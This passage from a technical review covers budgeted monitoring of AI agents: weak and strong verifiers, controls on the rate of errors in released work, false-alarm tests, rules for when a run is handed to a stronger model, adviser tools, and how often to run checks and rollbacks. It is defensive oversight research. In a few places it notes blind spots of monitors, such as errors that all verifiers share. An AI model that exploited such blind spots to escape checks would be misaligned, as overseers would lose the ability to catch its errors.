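Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on small Sudoku puzzles. The model proposed one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit often made the puzzle unsolvable. The table below shows their results for several error targets, with α and β equal. The last column gives the share of puzzles an operator could expect to solve with the same number of checks by choosing puzzles at random, checking every step of those, and relying on the weak score for the rest.

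| Method | Strong checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Random choice of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 5.32 | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| SSV, 1% target | 2.87 | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| SSV, 5% target | 2.06 | 42.1% | 37.7% |
| SSV, 10% target | 1.24 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| SSV, 30% target | 0.68 | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Weak score only | 0 | 33.6% | 33.6% |

At the 1% target, SSV used 46% fewer strong checks than checking everything and solved almost as many puzzles. Choosing which steps to check added about four percentage points over choosing puzzles at random. At the 30% target, that advantage disappeared. Tightening the target from 1% to 0.1% raised the number of checks to 3.31 without solving any more puzzles.

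Savings were smaller on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. SSV judged complete answers here, and the model could try again after a rejection. SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every answer reached 63.5% with 2.8. The weak scores explain much of the drop in savings. Their average distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5, was 0.467 on easy problems and 0.448 on medium ones but 0.358 on the hardest, so more scores fell in the region where SSV has to check.

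Error rates in these tests stayed much closer to their targets than the bound requires. With a target of 5% on MATH, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%. But Kiyani and colleagues varied the step sizes with the difficulty level and the target, and an operator with a new type of work wouldn't know the right step sizes in advance.

### Several weak verifiers

Hajihashemi and Shen found much larger errors when they ran SSV on their own streams, which alternated between blocks of easy and hard problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem, and one of two small Qwen models served as the weak verifier. With a target of 20% on MATH, SSV accepted 77% of wrong answers with the cheaper verifier and 58% with the more expensive one. It also missed this target on the other three datasets. These results don't contradict the theorem, because its bound is too loose on such a short stream.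 With the settings used in the example above, the extra terms in the bound come to about 0.8 after 400 wrong answers, and adding the 20% target brings the bound to about 100%.

Their own algorithm, OMVV, keeps a separate pair of thresholds for each weak verifier, because a score of 0.8 from one may mean something different from 0.8 from another. For each answer, it picks a verifier at random, with higher odds for those that have had lower losses. The loss combines the verifier's price with the squared gap between its score and the strong verifier's verdict. OMVV's regret against the best fixed verifier grows only as √T.

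On MATH, OMVV solved 73.3% of problems, while SSV solved 67.8% with one verifier and 69.8% with the other. OMVV accepted 16% of wrong answers. It also used less verification than SSV, at 0.31 of a strong check per answer instead of 0.37 and 0.34. As the problems got harder, OMVV shifted toward the more expensive verifier, and its probability of choosing the cheaper one fell from 0.55 to 0.19.

The choice of verifier may not be the main reason for this improvement. The two Qwen models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so their raw scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. OMVV also used a second signal, the share of the other four answers that agreed with the one under review. The comparison doesn't show how much the choice of verifier and the agreement signal each contributed.

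When a random check finds an error in an accepted answer, OMVV updates its thresholds but, unlike SSV, leaves the answer accepted. An operator should avoid copying this, because it spends part of the verification budget on a correction and then doesn't use it.

*CURVE* adjusts its acceptance thresholds without any strong verdicts, and weights each weak verifier according to how much the verifiers agree. This avoids the need for random checks, but agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the verifiers share.

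### Limits on errors in released work

SSV's target doesn't determine the share of errors in the work a customer receives, which is likely what the customer cares about. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 answers, and SSV lets through 10% of the wrong ones and all of the right ones. If 500 answers are wrong, the customer receives 50 wrong answers among 550, or 9%. If 50 are wrong, the customer receives 5 among 955, or 0.5%.

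*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) directly controls the error rate among released answers. Its example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check at any time, not just on average over a quarter. The method keeps an imaginary betting account for each of 15 possible score thresholds for releasing an answer. An account starts at 1, grows when answers that meet its threshold pass the check, and shrinks when they fail. If the threshold is unsafe, the account can't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a large balance is good evidence that the threshold is safe. The method uses the most permissive threshold whose account has grown large enough, and releases nothing until one has.

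With high probability, the error rate among released answers then never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. This requires that loosening the threshold never lowers the failure rate, that the model changes only between answers, and that it doesn't get worse too quickly. The method never breached its limit in 480 replayed streams from eight specialist benchmarks. It also had no breaches under sixteen deliberately difficult orderings of the answers, but in nine of those it released no answers.

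Khosravi and Huo also analyse checking only a random fraction of answers. The safety guarantee still holds, but the bound on the expected time to approve a threshold is inversely proportional to that fraction. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 20%, the true rate is 10% and the operator accepts a 5% risk of error. For a threshold that would release every answer, the bound is about 2,900 answers if the operator checks all of them, and 29,000 if the operator checks one in ten. Both cases need about 2,900 checks. Checking less often spreads those checks over a longer period, during which the agent releases less work than it safely could.

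### False alarms along a run

An operator can also use the weak scores to decide when to flag a whole run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as a statistical test repeated after every step. A false alarm is a flag on a run that would have succeeded.

Calibrated scores alone don't keep false alarms low. Suppose 35% of runs succeed and a scorer gives every run a score of 0.35 at every step. The scorer is calibrated, but a rule that flags any score below 0.4 flags every successful run. Repeated testing can raise the false alarm rate further, because a long run has many chances to fall below the threshold.

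E-valuator instead uses past runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It flags a run when this ratio exceeds a set level. To set the level, it finds the highest ratio that each successful past run reached at any step, and picks a level that few of them exceeded. This limits the chance that a successful run is ever flagged, however long it is. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues use, a 10% limit requires at least 49 successful past runs. The method also requires new runs to resemble the past ones.

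On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the operator's limit on false alarms was 40%. Flagging runs by their raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but also flagged 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. Stopping flagged runs also saves computation but lowers accuracy. On MATH, the agent used 84% of its usual tokens, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

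If each flag triggers one check, the limit on false alarms also limits the number of checks. Suppose a company has 200 runs a month and 40 fail. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it can expect at most 40 checks on failing runs and 16 on successful ones, or 56 in total. SSV gives no such limit. But a flag doesn't show which step went wrong, so an engineer may have to review everything the agent has done so far or take over the run.

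## When should a run be handed to a stronger model?

When a run looks likely to fail, the operator can pass the rest of it to an engineer or a stronger model instead of checking one step. A hand-over happens once and ends the smaller model's work, so the operator doesn't need to save any budget for later. The operator only has to decide when to hand over, using evidence that arrives step by step, which makes this an optimal-stopping problem.

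Shaikh works out the best rule for when a junior model should pass a task to a senior model. The junior model writes its answer in T steps and can hand off the task at any of them. A step can be as small as one token, the word or word fragment a language model produces at a time.

### A running belief in success

The rule relies on a belief, B_t, which is the probability that the junior's finished answer will be right given the signals up to step t. A signal might be the entropy of the next token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible continuations. Each signal updates the odds of success:

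new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the signal is in a successful run than in a failing one. In Shaikh's simulation, the junior succeeds on 60% of tasks, so the odds start at 1.5. Signals range from 0 to 1 and tend to be lower in successful runs. A first signal of 0.4 has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, which raises the odds to 3.4 and the belief to 77%. A first signal of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.44, which lowers the belief to 40%.

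Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent given whether the run succeeds. The operator also has to learn the ratios from past runs with known outcomes, because a model can have low entropy and still be wrong.

### The myopic threshold

The simulation uses these costs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the senior answers correctly | 0.9 |
| γ | cost of a hand-over | 0.15 |
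| D | cost of a wrong final answer | 1 |
| κ | cost of one junior step | 0.002 |
| T | number of steps | 40 |

Handing over now costs γ + (1 − q)D on average, which is 0.25. Letting the junior finish costs (T − t)κ for the remaining steps plus (1 − B_t)D for the risk of a wrong answer. Handing over is cheaper if

B_t < q − γ/D + (T − t)κ/D

At the first step, this threshold is 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828. It falls as fewer steps remain and reaches 0.75 at the last step.

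This rule, which Shaikh calls myopic, hands tasks over too early. The first threshold is well above the starting belief of 0.6, so the junior keeps the task only if its first signal is very encouraging. In the simulation, the rule hands over 62% of tasks after a single token, even though the junior would have solved 60% of all tasks.

The myopic rule wrongly treats continuing as a commitment to finish without help, when the operator can still hand over at the next step. Suppose the belief is 0.6 at step 39, and the last signal will move it to either 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chances. Handing over now gives a loss of 0.25. Waiting adds 0.002 for the extra step, after which the operator either keeps the junior's answer at 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.1, or hands over at 0.3, with a loss of 0.25. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.177, which is lower than the loss from handing over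 now. The myopic rule still hands over, because the belief is below its step-39 threshold of 0.752.

Waiting saves money because the operator can respond differently to good and bad news. It doesn't make success more likely, since the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is still 0.6.

### Adding the value of waiting

A dynamic programme includes this benefit by working backwards from the last step, as with the best policy for a fixed number of checks. Let V_t(b) be the lowest expected future cost at step t with belief b. Then

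V_T(b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)D, (1 − b)D }

V_t(b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)D, κ + average of V_(t+1)(B_(t+1)) }

The first option in each line is to hand the run to the stronger model. Shaikh proves that, under the independence assumption above, the best policy has one threshold for each step and hands the run over whenever the belief is at or below that step's threshold.

In the simulation, the thresholds rise slowly from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jump to 0.75 at the last step, when no more evidence can arrive. Each step costs only 0.002, so before the last step the operator should wait unless failure is almost certain. If each step cost 0.02, the threshold would be close to 1 for the first 20 steps, and the operator would hand over nearly every task at the start.

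The table below gives results for 40,000 simulated tasks. The last column adds the cost of wrong answers to the cost of computation.

| Rule | Correct answers | Computation per task | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Senior alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Myopic thresholds | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Junior finishes, then hand over if confidence is low | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
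| One constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Dynamic programme | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The dynamic programme reached 96.0% accuracy and handed 40% of tasks to the stronger model. A well-chosen constant threshold did almost as well, so the dynamic programme's main practical advantage is that it needs no tuning. If prices change, the operator can recompute the thresholds without collecting new data.

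Accuracy above the senior model's own 90% is an artefact of the simulation, which gives that model the same chance of success on every task, however hard. The gain from tracking a belief is also smaller than it first appears. A simpler rule that hands the run over at the first signal above a set level reached only 91.0% accuracy with a computation use of 0.114, but 95.6% with slightly more, 0.118.

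### What a wrong belief costs

In practice the operator has only an estimate of the belief, written B̂_t. An error in the estimate matters only if B_t and B̂_t fall on opposite sides of the threshold. At the myopic threshold, finishing and handing over cost the same. If the true belief lies a distance x from that threshold, the wrong choice costs Dx more than the right one. The threshold lies between the two beliefs, so x can't be larger than the gap between them. On average,

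extra cost ≤ D × average of |B_t − B̂_t|

The bound covers a single choice between finishing and handing over now, and it holds only at the myopic threshold. Suppose the operator instead uses a threshold of 0.5 at the last step, the true belief is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51. The operator keeps the answer, with an expected loss of 0.51, when handing over would have given a loss of 0.25. The 0.02 error in the belief therefore raises the expected loss by 0.26. Shaikh adds a term to the bound for other thresholds.

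The operator can't observe the true belief but can measure the estimate's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). At the myopic threshold, the extra cost is at most D times the square root of the gap between this score and the best score possible with the same signals. As with weak scores, calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the extra cost is small.

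The most damaging errors come from tasks on which the junior is confidently wrong. Shaikh simulated these by giving some failing tasks the signals of successful ones. When 30% of the failing tasks (about 12% of all tasks) had misleading signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%. No threshold can pick out these tasks, because their signals match those of successful runs.

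Shaikh concludes from this that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The simulation only partly supports this conclusion, because even with correct beliefs, using the myopic thresholds instead of the dynamic programme raised the total cost by 29%.

Another simulation used signals that each had a correlation of 0.6 with the one before, while the belief update still treated them as independent. The update then counts some evidence twice, which makes the belief too extreme. This did little damage, raising the total cost of the belief-based rule from 0.153 to 0.158 and lowering its accuracy from 95.8% to 95.6%. But the threshold was retuned for the correlated signals, so the damage could be larger for an operator who set it assuming independence.

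### A test on 257 programming tasks

Shaikh also tested hand-overs on 257 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, using unit tests to judge the answers. The junior was Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and the senior was its 7B version. The belief came from a statistical model of three measures of the junior's confidence, averaged over the tokens so far. The test used one constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the dynamic programme would have done better.

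| Rule | Tasks solved | Tokens generated, relative to the junior alone |
|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over during the answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |
| Junior finishes, then hand over if confidence is low | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Senior alone | 80.9% | not reported |

The streaming rule, which hands over during the answer, passed 37% of tasks to the senior, after the junior had written 29% of its answer on average. Stopping those answers early saved about as many tokens as the senior used. If the operator had handed over 37% of tasks at random, we would expect about 69% of tasks to be solved, so choosing them by belief added between five and six percentage points.

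These figures count tokens from the 7B and 1.5B models equally. If the price per token is instead proportional to model size, and the abandoned tasks were of average length, streaming costs about 1.9 times as much as the junior alone, and routing afterwards about 2.9 times as much. Streaming is still cheaper than routing afterwards, but its extra accuracy now adds to the cost.

The test also shows that a constant q is unrealistic. The senior solved 81% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the junior failed, or 56%, so even with a perfect hand-over rule the two models could have solved at most 83.3% of the tasks. An operator who uses the senior's overall success rate will overestimate the benefit of handing over a task that the junior is sure to fail.

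Early signals barely helped identify those tasks. At the start of an answer, a randomly chosen success had a higher belief than a randomly chosen failure only 51% of the time, which is about chance. By the end, this had risen to 76%. The value of waiting depends on such an improvement, but waiting also means paying for more of the junior's answer.

### Taking over a half-finished job

When a stronger model takes over a long agent run, it inherits the smaller model's file edits and reasoning history. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this to pass on, using the SWE-bench Verified tasks and two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The results below cover only tasks still running at the switch.

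| What the stronger model receives | Claude pair: solved, cost | GPT pair: solved, cost |
|---|---|---|
| No hand-over, smaller model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Edited files and full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Edited files and the smaller model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Nothing, so it starts again | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |
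| Stronger model from the start | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |

Passing on the full history recovered less than half of the difference in quality. With the Claude pair it was also the most expensive option, partly because the stronger model had to process the long history at every later step. Throwing away the smaller model's work and starting again solved more tasks for less money. (Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart results by combining separate runs of each model.)

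An operator should therefore estimate q and γ for each kind of hand-over and include a fresh start among the options. For the Claude pair, using the stronger model from the beginning was better than any of these hand-overs. But the switches came at preset points, whether or not the agent was struggling, so these results don't show what a well-timed hand-over could achieve. The type of work also matters. In a web-research test with the GPT pair, passing on the full history recovered 96% of the quality difference, although a fresh start was still cheaper.

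Lei and Huang (2026) tested the timing of the hand-over in *TACIT-Switch*. Their system adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions, and combines the total with features of the task to get a score. When the score crosses a threshold, the system permanently hands the run to the stronger model. For training, another model reads runs from tasks that the smaller model failed and the stronger one solved, and marks the range of steps where a hand-over might still have helped. This avoids having to run the stronger model from every possible step.

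Adaptive hand-over timing solved 159 of 274 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Handing over after 16 actions, the fixed point that worked best on development data, solved 137 at almost the same cost. In one run, the smaller model kept picking up a ladle and putting it down without washing it. The stronger model took over after the ninth action and finished the task in six more.

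The exact hand-over step seems to matter less than noticing the trouble. Lei and Huang compared hand-over points in 34 failed runs. The stronger model finished 21 tasks from the marked step, 23 from three steps earlier and 18 from three steps later. The system's total of trouble signs never falls, which is a weakness because an agent that has recovered from an early mistake is still closer to a hand-over.

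### Rules that hand control back

In other systems, the stronger model takes over for a few steps and then returns control. A badly timed intervention does less harm this way, but the operator again has to ration help over the run.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollab*, let the stronger model plan the task before the smaller one takes over. At each step, the model in control also reports whether the run is making progress. If the smaller model reports that it is stuck, the stronger model takes over for at most

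min{ B_max, B₀ + k × l }

steps, where l is the number of failure reports in a row and B_max is an upper limit. With their settings of B₀ = 2 and k = 2, the first failure report allows four steps and a second in a row allows six, if B_max permits. Control returns to the smaller model when the run makes progress or the allowance runs out.

On a Chinese web-research benchmark, this raised accuracy from the small model's 18.3% to 33.9%, close to the large model's 34.6%, at 1.36 times the large model's speed. The small model alone was only 1.54 times as fast as the large one because it needed more steps. On hard mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 8.0% to 21.1%, against the large model's 23.3%, at 2.31 times the large model's speed. The formula limits each takeover but not the number of takeovers, so it can't enforce a fixed budget for the run. It also depends on the small model detecting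 that it is stuck, so the large model is unlikely to take over when the small one is confidently wrong.

Some systems choose the model separately for each step. *R2V Agent* (2026) uses a lightweight verifier to score proposed actions and calls the stronger model only when the estimated risk passes a threshold. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) tested a similar system, STEPGATE, on a small set of scripted tasks. With the stronger model taking 30% of the actions, STEPGATE completed 69.0% of runs, compared with 57.0% when choosing one model for each whole task, 60.0% when handing over steps at random, and 48.0% when using the smaller model alone.

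Returning control to the smaller model can also waste the stronger model's help. In a separate ALFWorld test by Lei and Huang, a permanent hand-over solved 61 of 134 tasks, while a rule that returned control after each assisted step solved 42 at similar cost. The smaller model solved only 17 alone, and it may have been too weak to build on a single good action. An operator should probably prefer temporary help if the smaller model can handle most steps, and a permanent hand-over otherwise.

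### Adviser models and caps on their use

AI companies now sell a version of this in which the smaller model keeps control throughout. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool that lets a smaller model consult a stronger one during a task. The stronger model reads the whole conversation and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. OpenRouter offers a similar tool that works with any model on its service.

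In Anthropic's launch tests, adding an Opus adviser raised Sonnet's score on a multilingual coding benchmark by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. Adding an Opus adviser to Haiku raised its score on a web-research benchmark from 19.7% to 41.2%. In a later test, described in Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the price.

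The options for limiting use vary by product:

| Product | Limit on adviser calls |
|---|---|
| Claude API | Optional cap per turn, unlimited by default |
| Claude Code | No setting to cap or force calls |
| Claude Managed Agents | No cap on calls, but the operator can set a spending budget for the session |

According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, an agent that reaches the API's cap on calls per turn continues without further advice. A turn can include many actions. To limit calls over a whole conversation, developers have to count them and remove the tool when the budget runs out. The smaller model decides when to call, so a cap of three limits spending but doesn't stop the model from using all three calls on early, minor decisions.

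Anthropic's tests suggest that badly timed calls to the adviser do some harm. A reminder to consult the adviser before the second step raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points when it hadn't yet called. But on tasks where the first call normally came at the seventh step or later, the same reminder was linked to a drop of 3 to 4 points. An early call can come before the model has gathered enough context for useful advice, and it can replace a better-timed one. For coding, Anthropic recommends one call after the model has read a few files and, on difficult tasks, another after it has written its changes and run the tests.

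## When are evenly spaced checks good enough?

If the weak score is the same at every step or is unrelated to errors, the operator has no reason to check one step rather than another and can only choose how often to check. Suppose also that errors are silent, meaning that the agent continues without noticing them, and that one check can cover every step since the last check. A failed check triggers a rollback, in which the run returns to its last accepted state and the agent retries the steps since then.

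Frequent checks take up the engineer's time, but when checks are rare, more work is lost at each failure. Operators of large computers have faced a similar tradeoff since the 1970s.

### A rule from computing

From time to time, a long calculation on a supercomputer saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, so it can restart from there after a crash. Unlike a check, a checkpoint doesn't test whether the work is right.

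John Young published a rule for the time between checkpoints in 1974. Suppose a checkpoint takes time C, crashes come once every μ on average, and the computer saves once every T. Saving then uses a fraction C/T of the time. A crash loses half an interval on average, so crashes waste a further T/(2μ). The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2Cμ)

Daly later refined the rule by adding the recovery time to μ. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a machine with 100,000 parts, each of which fails once a century on average. Some part fails every 8.76 hours on average, so if a checkpoint takes 10 minutes, the machine should save a checkpoint about every 100 minutes.

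They also prove that equal intervals are best if crashes are memoryless, meaning the chance of a crash in the next minute is always the same. The expected time to get through an interval grows faster than its length. If two intervals start out equal, making one ten minutes longer therefore adds more expected time than making the other ten minutes shorter saves.

Silent errors change the rule in two ways. First, the computer finds the error only at the next check, so it loses the whole interval instead of half. The 2 under the square root disappears, and C now includes the time the check takes. Second, the latest checkpoint may also contain the error. In one example by Aupy and colleagues, the machine keeps its last three checkpoints, and errors show up on their own after about 18 minutes on average. During ten days of work, the chance that an error spoils all three is 1 in 2,617. If saving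 a checkpoint becomes ten times faster, the best interval falls to under 35 minutes and that chance rises to one half, because three checkpoints cover a much shorter period. Checking the state just before saving it removes this risk.

When a check takes much longer than saving a checkpoint, the machine can save several checkpoints for each check. With 100-second checks and 6-second checkpoints, checking every third checkpoint works best. The gain is small because, after a failed check, the machine uses more checks to find the last good checkpoint.

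### The law for agent runs

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this law for language-model agents in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. A run has n steps, and each goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The operator checks every k steps. Each step takes one model call, and each check takes c. Checks are always accurate, and an error never corrects itself, so the state after k steps is right only if all k steps were right.

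- One attempt at a segment of k steps costs k + c.
- The attempt passes with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a segment takes (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average.
- The run has n/k segments.

The expected cost is therefore

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

To find the best k, we can take the logarithm of the cost per step:

ln(T(k)/n) = ln(1 + c/k) + βk, where β = −ln(1 − ε)

The first term falls as k grows, because more steps share the price of each check. The second term rises, because each failure wastes more work. The two effects balance when k(k + c) = c/β, and the positive solution is

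k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

If errors are rare and checks aren't too expensive, this is close to √(c/ε).

Suppose the agent gets 4.9% of steps wrong and a check costs 0.874 of a model call. Then β is 0.0502 and k* is about 3.8. For a run of 16 steps, the formula gives these costs:

| Steps between checks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in model calls | 31.5 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 37.7 |

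Without any checks the run costs 16 calls, but it comes out right only 45% of the time.

The operator needs only a rough estimate of the error rate ε. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval between checks by a factor of only about two. Checking twice as often as the best schedule adds 7% to the cost, and checking half as often adds 11%.

If the engineer has to read every step in a segment, checking a longer segment takes more work. If that work is entirely proportional to k, longer segments save nothing and the operator should check every step. If a check takes a fixed amount of work v plus an extra η for each step, the formula for k* still works with c replaced by v/(1 + η). For example, a check that takes 2 calls plus half a call per step is best run about every 4.5 steps, while one that always takes 2 calls is best run about every 5.4.

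### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a synthetic task of 16 steps. At each step, the model had to multiply a number by one constant, add another and keep the last 16 digits, with new constants each time. The error rate of 4.9% and the check price of 0.874 come from their calibration runs.

The first experiment used an ordinary program as a perfect check and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The best of the tested intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the law had predicted. The match at 16 calls per check is weaker evidence than the other two, because the formula gives nearly the same total for an interval of 8 steps (71.7 calls) as for 16 (71.5 calls). Comparing predicted and measured totals is more informative. With a check every four steps, each counted as one call, the prediction was 24.4 calls and the measured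 average was 24.2.

The second test compared policies on 100 new chains, with a target of at most 10% failures. The policies included unchecked runs, voting among repeated samples, checks on single steps, and rollback. A rule fixed in advance selected rollback with a check every four steps. That policy failed on 1 of the 100 chains and averaged 25.2 calls, the fewest of any policy certified to meet the target.

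The forecast for this policy was also 25.2, whereas the bare formula gives 23.8. Zhao and colleagues don't explicitly explain the difference, but their appendix suggests that the forecast probably included the learned verifier's error rates, which the calibration runs measured. The bare formula assumes a perfect verifier. A verifier that wrongly rejected about one correct segment in twenty would account for the whole gap. When the verifier was perfect, the forecast number of attempts per segment (1.222) matched the formula exactly.

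Checking was easier in the tournament than in most agent work. Before each check, ordinary code combined the steps of a segment into one formula without using any of the verification budget, so checking four steps was no harder than checking one. An engineer can't reduce four edits to a billing system to a single formula. Zhao and colleagues also built chains of 16 linked problems from MATH, where checking every step got all 70 chains entirely right and a single call for the whole chain got 64 right. They didn't vary the interval between checks in that test, so the results aren't evidence for or against the law.

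The law was also more accurate than its assumptions would suggest. Error rates varied sharply from one state of the chain to another, so a single ε doesn't describe the data well. One of the theorems covers varying error rates. If the chance of an error at the next step always lies between two limits, regardless of earlier steps, the expected number of calls lies between the values of T(k) at those limits. With limits of 2% and 10%, checking every four steps takes between 21.1 and 29.7 calls on average.

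Those limits must also hold after a rollback, which is harder to guarantee. An agent that misread a file may misread it again, and then each retry takes as much work as the first attempt and fixes nothing. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewing model chooses how far back to go. The system shows the reviewer how often the agent has already restarted from each saved state without success. If something in a saved state would cause the same failure again, the reviewer picks the latest saved state without that obstacle.

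### When the check makes mistakes

A real verifier sometimes accepts wrong steps and rejects right ones. Zhao and colleagues work out the consequences for an operator who checks every step. Let p_a be the chance that a check accepts a wrong step and p_r the chance that it rejects a right one. The operator runs t checks on each step and accepts it only if all of them pass. Otherwise the agent tries the step again. Then

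odds that an accepted step is wrong = ε/(1 − ε) × (p_a/(1 − p_r))^t

attempts per accepted step = 1/[(1 − ε)(1 − p_r)^t + ε · p_a^t]

Each extra check multiplies the odds by p_a/(1 − p_r). Repeated checks therefore help only if the verifier accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. If it never accepts a wrong step, one check is enough.

Suppose the agent gets 5% of steps wrong, and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of right ones. If a check costs as much as a step, a run of twelve steps works out like this:

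| Checks on each step | Accepted steps that are wrong | Attempts per step | Cost per step | Runs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.16 | 2.3 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 1.30 | 3.9 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 1.44 | 5.8 | 0.7% |

(Stopping at the first rejection makes the checks cheaper without changing the error rates.)

The table assumes that repeated checks of the same step make independent mistakes, which is often wrong because a convincing error may pass every check. If one wrong step in five always passes and the others never do, a single check still leaves 1.2% of accepted steps wrong, but three checks leave 1.4%. The extra checks catch no more errors and reject more correct steps. In the tests on GPT-6 Astra, the verifier's error rate depended on what it was checking, so an operator should measure the effect of a second check before adding one.

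An unreliable check on every step can work well alongside a reliable check of a long segment. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent takes 1,020 steps and gets 5% of them wrong. A light check takes a fifth as much work as a step, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. A perfect check of a segment takes as much work as two steps.

| Policy | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Perfect check about every 5 steps | 1.81 |
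| Two light checks on every step, with up to a 5% chance of an error in the run | 1.63 |
| One light check on every step and a perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The light checks catch nearly all the errors, so the perfect check rarely finds one and the operator can wait much longer between perfect checks.

### When the number of checks has a cap

The checkpoint law sets no cap on the number of checks. A failed check has to be repeated after the rollback, so an operator with a hard cap should reserve some checks for repeats.

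Suppose an operator can run up to three perfect checks on a twelve-step job, and the agent gets 5% of steps wrong. If the operator checks every four steps, all three segments have to pass the first time, which happens in 54% of runs. Checking every six steps leaves one check for a retry, and the chance of finishing with every step accepted rises to 83%. If the operator checks only at the end, the agent can attempt the whole job up to three times, and the chance is 90%.

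The later checks use more of the agent's time, raising the average number of steps from 12 to 14.8 and then to 20. This is probably worthwhile when the engineer's time is much scarcer than the agent's, but only if errors do no lasting harm before the check.

### What a saved state is worth to a coding agent

The law assumes that repeating a step costs as much as doing it the first time. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, tested a related assumption on a coding agent that used GPT-5.4. They took 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, stopped the agent partway through and measured how long it took to recover. Each comparison had two branches, one with a particular checkpoint and one without it. The main results cover the ten tasks that the agent solved:

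| Checkpoint | Original work it protected | Recovery time it saved |
|---|---|---|
| The first one | 156.5 seconds | 100.0 seconds |
| A second one, one step later | 41.8 seconds | −1.1 seconds |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the first checkpoint. The 95% interval for the second one's effect runs from −9.5 to 8.4 seconds, so it may have helped or hurt slightly. Under Young's rule, it would have been worth the full 41.8 seconds. But when an agent restarts, it works out a solution again rather than replaying its earlier actions, and it may get there faster or by another route.

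If redoing work takes fewer resources than doing it the first time, the best interval between checks is longer than k*. This pilot doesn't directly show that the interval should be longer, because Akewar and Ranjan injected crashes rather than silent errors. An agent can reach the same answer again after a crash, but it has to find a different one after a failed check.

Checkpoint placement also had little chance to matter in the pilot, because runs had only three or four steps, and the first step took 74% of the time and contained about 25 of the agent's 29 tool calls. Checkpoints within that first step might have made a difference, but the pilot had none there. On the three tasks with four steps, a checkpoint after the second step did better than one after the third by an average of 8.6 seconds. Even this small difference was longer than the roughly 4.4 seconds it took to create a checkpoint.

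### When a fixed interval loses

A score can reduce only the calls used for checks and wasted work. In the 16-step example, checking every four steps takes 23.8 calls. If a score revealed every error immediately and required no calls itself, the task would take 16/0.951, or 16.8 calls. A score can therefore save at most 7 calls, and a noisy one would save less.

When cε is small, evenly spaced checks add about 2√(cε) to the cost of each step. If the agent gets one step in a thousand wrong and the check price stays at 0.874, they add about 6%, so the operator has little to gain from building a better score.

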